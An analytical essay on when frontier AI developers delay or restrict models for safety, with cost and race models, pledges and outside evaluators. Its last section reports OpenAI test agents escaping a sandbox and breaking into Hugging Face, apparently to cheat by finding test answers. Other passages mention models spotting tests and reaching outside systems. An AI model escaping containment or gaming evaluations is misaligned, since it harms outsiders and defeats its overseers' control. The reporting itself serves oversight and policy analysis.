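# When AI developers change product strategy toward safety, and what other industries show

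## What counts as a change of strategy toward safety

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; and Meta. Chinese firms such as Moonshot sell cheaper competing models. These companies sometimes delay, restrict or abandon a product because it could hurt people, but more often they do not. People who want more restraint disagree about what produces it, and they cannot settle that disagreement until they agree on how to recognize restraint from outside a company.

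Developers earn money from AI mainly through subscriptions to their own applications and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other businesses build the model into their products and pay for what they use. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, traced most of that company's revenue to the API, whereas OpenAI relied on ChatGPT. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Unlike Google and Meta, which have advertising and other businesses, Anthropic has almost no business besides AI. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported from the company's share-offering documents. A company in that position risks a good part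 of its future income whenever it holds back a new model.

### Where a developer can stop

Development has four stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL) training, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well. The developer's staff then use the model internally to write code or run experiments. Release comes last and can be partial, since a company can sell only to selected customers or block certain kinds of request.

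Developers have held models back at every one of these stages. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, and OpenAI paused some RL training and some internal use in the summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An earlier, smaller delay affected a release. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered tests, even though he was closing a funding round and rivals were about to launch their own models. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

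The stage at which a company delays work determines who notices and when the company loses sales. Customers notice a late release immediately, but a late training run doesn't reduce the current quarter's sales and isn't visible to outsiders. When OpenAI announced its pause, chief executive Sam Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases, 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

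### The definition

A safety shift is a change in what a company builds, releases or spends money on that is meant to reduce harm and requires the company to give up revenue, time or staff. The week Anthropic spent testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly qualifies, because concern about a possible weapon delayed the launch, though only by a few days in a crowded market.

A bug fix does not qualify, because it leaves the company no worse off overall. If a coding assistant deletes its users' files, the users leave, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. Security work is harder to classify. Anthropic found and repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The public benefits from those repairs, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes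 information, could run the model without any safeguards. But any company protects its trade secrets. Security work therefore counts as a shift toward safety only to the extent that the company does more of it than its commercial interest requires, and nobody has a good measure of that.

Public statements also fall outside the definition. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI said in a post signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, pointed out that the post contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI may yet act on the post, but until it does, there is no change of strategy to count.

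Policy documents are harder to classify because some of them lead to action. Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet episode, Anthropic had already published a safety framework that sets out which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. Writing the framework took staff time, but it was a promise about future conduct. The change of strategy came when Amodei let a launch date slip.

The remaining case is a delay with an ordinary commercial cause. Training runs can fail, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," as quoted by Financial Express. Developers also run short of computing power because they bid against much richer technology companies for the same chips. A company with either problem has reason to prefer a more flattering explanation for its late product.

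### Four signs

An outsider can look for time lost, for features or customers refused, for staff and computing power moved, and for revenue forgone.

Outsiders usually can't measure how much time a company gave up, because the company doesn't disclose one of the two dates they would need. Refusals to sell are easier to check, because customers who want the product know they can't have it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, as Tech Trenches recounted. But a refusal may not be a safety decision, since a company without enough chips to serve everyone has to turn some customers away anyway.

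Shifts in staff and computing power show more directly what a company gives up. Business Today reported that Anthropic moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams (inference is the running of a finished model) to security, alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend) and monitoring, and that by late November 2026 it was moving well over a hundred. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security.

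Showing a change takes measurements from two different times, and developers tend to publish only one. Anthropic disclosed that safety took 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Without a figure for a comparable week in an earlier year, the 6 percent could be a rise or a fall. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports these figures and adds that the company's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research.

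Forgone revenue would persuade most people that a developer had changed strategy, but nobody can observe sales that never took place. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei calling Anthropic's delays "costly" but gave no figure, and the company's accounts don't include one. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 percent to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence that caution reduced sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, attributed the fall to a run of models that users disliked and a strong competing product from OpenAI.

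### The attribution problem

A company can show all four signs without having acted for safety's sake, and most of what outsiders know about motives comes from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. He admitted in the same essay that, in the company's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," a line that Ball singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

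Companies also describe the same decision differently to different audiences. Two months later, Amodei (2026) told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz found that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. Investors and the public want to hear different things, so either account could be slanted.

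Several causes usually act at once. OpenAI paused its training a few weeks after its own models had attacked another company's systems, and around the time it judged that a coming model might be dangerous enough to need its strictest safeguards. In the same month, investors were complaining that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion. 刘 reported that readers suspected "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders can hardly tell a real safety pause from such an excuse. There is no evidence that OpenAI's run was going badly. A company short of growth loses more from a real pause, but it also has more to gain from disguising a failure as one.

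Share prices do not settle the question either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the pretraining delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI. If investors were rewarding the delay, it might have cost the company nothing overall. But Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and declined to say how much of the rise had to do with safety.

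Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. This seems to me the most serious of these difficulties, because a company that measures a delay from a private plan can claim any length for it.

### What good evidence would be

A dated plan that the company published before anything went wrong would remove that difficulty. If a developer promises a launch in June and launches in September, anyone can measure the delay. Developers seldom publish such dates for training runs.

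Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings. The State of AI, a newsletter, described the risk section of such a filing as a set of representations that management makes under legal liability, unlike an essay or an interview. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explained that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims during their review. The staff do not certify that the filing is accurate, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice to that effect.

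A warning in a share-offering filing that safety measures *could* slow the company down is easy to make, and lawyers like to include as many warnings as possible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that sprawling lists of risks are common. A statement that the company *has* delayed something is a claim of fact, and a false one invites a lawsuit. Anthropic's filing contains both kinds of statement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports the factual one, that Anthropic put off pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. This is good evidence that a delay took place, but weaker evidence about the reason.

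An outside auditor with access to the original schedule and the people who changed it could examine the reason for the change. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did something close to this in the autumn of 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But METR was estimating how fast the company's models were improving, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

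The remaining kind of evidence is a similar company that did not change. If two developers face the same chip market and the same investors, and only the one that had an accident slows down, the accident becomes a better explanation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* makes this kind of comparison in its headline. The comparison is rough because Meta also has an advertising business, so the two companies differ in more than their recent accidents.

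### Two invented cases

A developer plans to launch a model on March 1. In February its testers find that the model gives usable help with attacks on water systems, and fixing this will take six weeks. In the same week a supplier warns that the chips needed to serve customers will arrive eight weeks late. The company launches eight weeks late and says the delay was for safety.

The chip shortage alone would have delayed the launch by the full eight weeks, so the safety repair added no delay and the late launch doesn't count as a shift toward safety. The company may well have been willing to wait six weeks for the repair without the shortage, but it never had to. The repair itself could still count if the company took twenty engineers off its next model to do it, because that would have moved staff from product work to safety. Minutes recording a decision to wait, dated before the supplier's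 warning, would strengthen the company's case considerably. If a rival with the same supplier and no safety problem also launched eight weeks late, that would confirm that the shortage was enough to cause the delay.

In the other case, a developer removes a feature that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Fraudsters had been using it to impersonate relatives. Few paying customers used it, and it brought in $2 million of the developer's $5 billion in annual revenue.

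This case does meet the definition, since the company gave up revenue to reduce harm, and the removal may prevent more fraud than delaying an entire model by a month would. But it is weak evidence about what makes companies change strategy. A developer that gives up 0.04 percent of its revenue after a newspaper campaign might not give up 10 percent. And if the feature cost $3 million a year to run, the company made money by removing it, and the case no longer meets the definition. The harm averted and the money lost therefore need separate entries.

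### The conditions, and three older industries

Companies and their critics credit safety shifts to a fairly stable list of conditions, meaning features of a company or its surroundings that make a shift more likely:

- the commercial cost of waiting, including what rivals do in the meantime
- incidents
- thresholds that a company writes down in advance
- boards and corporate structure
- investors, customers and employees
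- lawsuits, insurers and regulators

They can overlap, and sometimes they leave a company little choice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

The AI cases are few, and most date from 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to know whether the changes will last. Aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power have much longer histories. Like AI developers, companies in these industries sell products that can kill people who had no say in the design, and they lose money when a product is delayed. Accident reports, court files and drug withdrawals show what the companies did next, often over decades.

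*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering weapons and treaties as well as domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and quick to change, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close resemblance, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is also a lesson. This argument supports using older industries as a source of questions and warnings, but it does not justify copying their institutions and expecting the same results.

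The comparison with older industries is weak when it comes to testing. Engineers in those industries know many of the ways a wing, a drug or a reactor can fail, and can test for them. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told investors that unexpected capabilities may appear in training and go unnoticed until after release, and that a model may recognize when it is being tested. A developer that holds a model back "until it is safe" therefore has a less definite standard to meet than an aircraft maker with a cracked part.

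The older products are also physical, so an airline can ground an aircraft and a drug maker can recall a batch. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers faster than either, but it cannot recall stolen weights. A model can also be dangerous before it is sold, unlike an aircraft that is still being designed. According to Hindustan Times, four of Anthropic's models reached external computer systems while they were still being evaluated.

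Finally, the older industries have long-established regulators that can keep a product off the market. WPXI reported that at the end of November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a law that would block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. If an aircraft or drug maker held a product back because a regulator could refuse approval, its conduct helps show what AI developers might do under such a law, but is a poor guide to what they will do without one.

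## What a delay costs, and how rivals change the sum

When a developer decides whether to hold back a model, it can weigh the losses that waiting would avert for it against the sales and market position that waiting would cost it. It gains from a delay if

d × s × L is greater than c × t + q × V

The left side is what the company saves by delaying. L is the total harm an accident would do to everyone, d is how much the delay lowers the probability of that accident, and s is the share of the harm that would fall on the company through lost customers, damages and fines. The right side is what the delay costs the company, which is c in lost profit for each of t weeks, plus an added chance, q, of losing a lead worth V over its rivals.

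In an invented example, a developer could spend six weeks on extra safeguards that would lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would do $100 billion of harm, so the delay would spare the world $2 billion on average. But the developer would bear only 10 percent of the harm, so it would save only $0.2 billion. Six weeks without the new model would cost it $0.6 billion, at $0.1 billion a week. The delay would also raise its chance of losing a lead worth $10 billion by 5 percentage points, which would cost another $0.5 billion on average. In total, the delay would cost the developer $1.1 billion and save it $0.2 billion, so it launches on time.

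The other 90 percent of the harm is an external cost, meaning it falls on people other than the company that caused it. If courts or customers made the company bear 40 percent of the harm, waiting would save it $0.8 billion, which is still less than the delay would cost. But if its rivals also waited, the delay would not add to its risk of losing its lead. The cost of waiting would then drop to $0.6 billion, less than the company would save.

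| Share of harm the company bears | Saving from waiting | Alone (cost $1.1bn) | If rivals also wait (cost $0.6bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.2bn | launches | launches |
| 40% | $0.8bn | launches | waits |
| 60% | $1.2bn | waits | waits |

With these figures, rivals affect the company's decision only when it bears between 30 and 55 percent of the harm. Below 30 percent, it launches whatever the others do, because lost sales alone exceed what it would save by delaying. An agreement to delay among companies that bear very little of the harm they cause would therefore collapse even if they all trusted each other.

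The sum is much simpler than a real decision. Nobody has a good estimate of d for an accident that has never happened. A company can't lose more than it owns, so for the largest disasters s shrinks as L grows. The sum also leaves out conscience, which may lead an executive to refuse to risk strangers' lives even when the harm would cost the company nothing. And a delay by one company may protect the public less than d suggests, because a rival may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

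Still, the sum makes it easier to see what each of the conditions for a safety shift could change:

- Incidents raise a company's estimate of d, and sometimes of L.
- Thresholds written in advance make it costly to launch in breach of a public promise. If rivals adopt the same thresholds, q falls too.
- Boards and corporate structure determine whether somebody with the power to stop a launch may count the harm to outsiders, which works like a larger s.
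- Investors affect V, since a company that has to keep raising money loses more when it falls behind.
- Customers and employees raise s if they leave after an accident, but raise c if they leave during a delay.
- Lawsuits raise s after the event, and insurers charge for it beforehand.
- Regulators can raise s with fines, and can bring q close to zero by making every competitor wait.

### The race model

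*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious AI developers are when the prize for finishing first is very large. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the winner's level of precaution. If the AI doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster.

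Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its precautions becomes a little more likely to win. Trimming helps it more when enmity is high, and less when μ is high, because differences in skill then decide most races. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases trimming only makes its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance at a precaution level of μ / (e × n), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

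When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams therefore take half of full precautions and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80 percent risk. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Halving e removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

More surprisingly, the danger rises as the teams learn more about capabilities. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and drops its precautions just far enough to stay ahead, which makes close races dangerous.

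Both results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to OpenAI and Anthropic, because Armstrong's model has a single finish line, whereas real developers sell one AI model after another, and the company in second place still earns billions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates Armstrong's model as a static game, in which teams cannot observe and respond to a rival's actions. *To regulate or not* (2019) has the race run over many rounds, in which cautious participants give up some of their payoff, while reckless ones move faster but risk a setback of their own. Over many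 rounds, a company could also punish a rival that skimps on safety or reward one that waits. Armstrong's model doesn't allow teams to do either, and it has no regulator.

The model also leaves out the external cost. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, as if each bore all of the harm (s = 100 percent), so teams skimp on safety only because they dislike losing. A real company that would bear a tenth of the harm has a further reason to skimp, so the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

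A little evidence comes from people playing such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They tended to respond to the opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in an experiment risk far less than a chief executive does, but the result suggests that the runner-up may not wait just because the leader does.

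Companies hurry because they compete for commercial leadership (q × V) and because each counts only its own part of a shared danger (a low s). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two forces. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research.

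If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But that share depends on the order of the changes, as in the invented example, where neither a higher s nor waiting rivals would have been enough alone. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

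Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on his assumptions. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose that share. Discounting and the shared danger couldn't explain so much haste, so he attributed the rest to the contest. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that the contest is strong.

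His more useful result concerns a lab that adopts the pace of the common rule alone. Its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls by much less than it would if every lab followed the rule. Slowing down also takes large sacrifices in his model. Labs that halve the share of computing power they use for research finish only about four months later, because they keep acquiring chips in the meantime.

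### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining for at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve alignment. He also said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one led to the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If that is right, the case is unusual, because something other than an accident would have to explain it.

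Besides moving a date and reassigning staff, the company began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News. It was also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. Small-scale research and development continued throughout.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the delay's costs or benefits, but some of the costs can be roughly estimated. Its third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a week, so losing 1 percent of revenue for six weeks would mean losing about $78 million. That is revenue, not profit, and Anthropic would lose it months later, when the next model would otherwise have gone on sale. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept adding to its existing line. Tech Trenches listed Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two further models on November 9, and concluded that the products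 bringing in this quarter's sales had arrived on schedule.

The risk to the company's lead probably mattered more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay halves a three-month lead if rivals keep going. The loss may be greater than it would have been a year earlier, since METR estimated in its autumn review that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. According to WPXI, Amodei also estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

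But OpenAI had paused training of its own most capable models in September. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, described the delay as a recent decision, so Anthropic may well have made it knowing that its closest rival had lost time too. That would have made q smaller than usual.

The purpose of the delay also matters. Stolen weights would be a stolen trade secret, so s is high for the security work, and even a purely self-interested company might have waited for it. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, which would have made a theft especially expensive. Alignment work protects outsiders more, but nobody outside the company can tell how the six weeks divide between security and alignment.

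The prospectus disclosed the delay five weeks before the essay appeared, so Anthropic can't have invented it for the essay, and Tech Trenches accepted that the company had moved something. But outsiders can't check the dates or tell when the work is finished. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January, and Anthropic alone decides what would satisfy it.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Human researchers can use the time to study the model's properties. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has judged the model safe for internal use.

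The company probably loses little from this delay, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and go without the new one's improvements for only two weeks. Amodei wants a law to impose a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic has named nobody to check the 14 days or to log which jobs used the new model, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as either.

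### Pledges that depend on rivals

In September, Amodei had proposed three steps toward what he called pacing the frontier: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. The limits on speed had to wait for the rest of the industry and in part for governments, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". He wanted q to fall before Anthropic accepted a delay.

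By November Anthropic was bearing the cost of a delay without asking its rivals to do the same. The newsletter Tech Trenches compared this with a pledge from June that applied only if every rival joined in, which it had called "a pledge that never has to be kept." Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He now wants legislation to do what a voluntary agreement can't. His proposed law would allow models with inadequate safeguards to be blocked, and would require risk assessments when a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.

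OpenAI's position depends more on other companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI could join a coordinated slowdown, though rivals might refuse. In the same week, the company was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A company short of chips gives up less by agreeing to slow down, although nothing in the report suggests that the shortage was Altman's reason.

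On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76.

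Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people, with limits that could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI had made its September pause "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This is the position of the company in the middle row of the table, which would wait if it could be sure the others would too.

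OpenAI's proposal still lacks many of the terms that would make it dependable. It sets no threshold and names no enforcement body, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the post sets no penalty for crossing a limit. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI named no new step it would take if its rivals refused, apart from publishing the perplexity figures, which are commercially sensitive.

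Perplexity is also an awkward measure to write into an agreement. Developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they are based on its internal code. The measure misses improvements from later stages of training, such as better step-by-step reasoning. Developers who had stopped at an agreed perplexity could still compete on those improvements, so a company that slowed down in every respect would still risk its lead.

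If Armstrong and colleagues are right about the effects of information, publishing the figures might make the race more dangerous, because each company can now see more precisely how close OpenAI is. But the teams in their model cannot make agreements, and an agreement depends on members knowing what the others are doing. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh which found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can hinder trust. Disclosure without an agreement could well be the worst combination, so OpenAI's rivals have a reason to answer its proposal quickly.

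IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to accept the same measurements and restrictions. Diario TI reports that Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step toward a common measure. Google signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, but it does not limit speed. If Google keeps releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic wait, q stays well above zero for both.

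### Whether anyone can see a rival wait

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing trust. They would have nearly the same access as employees, and one of their tasks would be to check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments. Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman publicly backed the idea in September and promised to match Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic says it has since begun working with such evaluators.

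Mowshowitz examined in detail the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organizations on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

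The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

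Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

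None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the most important gap for a rival deciding whether to wait. If OpenAI promised to stop training for two months, Anthropic could not use these agreements to find out whether it had stopped. Apollo may still learn a great deal about deceptive models, which could reduce the risk of an accident.

### Sincerity and self-interest

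The cost comparison gives some support to companies that call for joint limits while continuing to race. A developer that bears 40 percent of the harm in the invented example would sincerely prefer that everybody wait, but would refuse to be the first to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted some costs, if their accounts of the pauses are right. In his November essay, Amodei opposed weakening AI companies' existing liability for harm they cause through carelessness, and argued that states should mostly remain free to regulate more strictly than the federal government. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, strongly agreed with him on both. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for more exposure to lawsuits.

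Critics reply that the rules would suit the companies proposing them. Tech Trenches argued that government testing, an embedded evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days are overheads that Anthropic can afford after raising $81 billion in its share offering. The law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so a challenger would take on the same overheads, with a fraction of the money, just as it became a serious competitor. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, but newcomers can still struggle in a thriving industry.

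Whether a joint limit protects the leader depends on its form. If every developer has to wait six weeks, the gaps between them stay the same, and a company in second place loses the chance to take the lead that it would have had if the leader had waited alone. In the invented example, that chance is worth $0.5 billion, based on a 5 percent probability of gaining a $10 billion lead. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader stops when it reaches the ceiling and the others can catch up. OpenAI's proposed limits would therefore do less than Amodei's waiting periods to preserve the current ranking of the top developers, provided that the followers can afford to meet the same safety requirements.

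Customers could lose under either form. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' own expected gains, and he notes that it leaves out consumers' losses from slower progress and harm to outsiders. Competition authorities distrust agreements to hold back products because such agreements may benefit the companies even if they make nobody safer.

Both sides can cite what the companies have done. The Next Web reported that, in the first half of 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. Amodei has also had to deny that Anthropic wants to protect its business with a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. He calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

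In October the press obtained a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches described it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law, and six weeks later Amodei published an essay that took nearly the opposite position from the bill. He may have changed his mind, or the company may ask for weaker rules in private than in public. The next draft it takes to Congress will be better evidence of the company's position than the essay, because legislators could enact it.

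## Incidents caused by the companies' own models

People who expect little from voluntary restraint often believe that companies change course only after doing harm they cannot deny. The cost comparison partly supports this belief, because a company can learn from an accident that it had underestimated the danger. In 2026, models from several frontier developers got into other organizations' computer systems during tests. The companies' responses are a first test of this belief.

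An incident is a failure in which a developer's own model harms people outside the company or breaks into their systems. In a near miss, the safeguards fail but no outsider is harmed. A warning is evidence that a failure could happen, such as a worrying test result or strange model behavior inside the company. If the claim is right, we would expect companies to respond strongly to incidents and weakly to near misses and warnings.

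### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had removed some of their usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

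Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, and the investigators later recovered a record of some 17,600 actions. The direct damage was small, because the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

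Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned this only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. By then, OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet.

The behavior behind the July attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments and failed to act on them. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company's models also obtained non-public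 data from Australian government websites in June.

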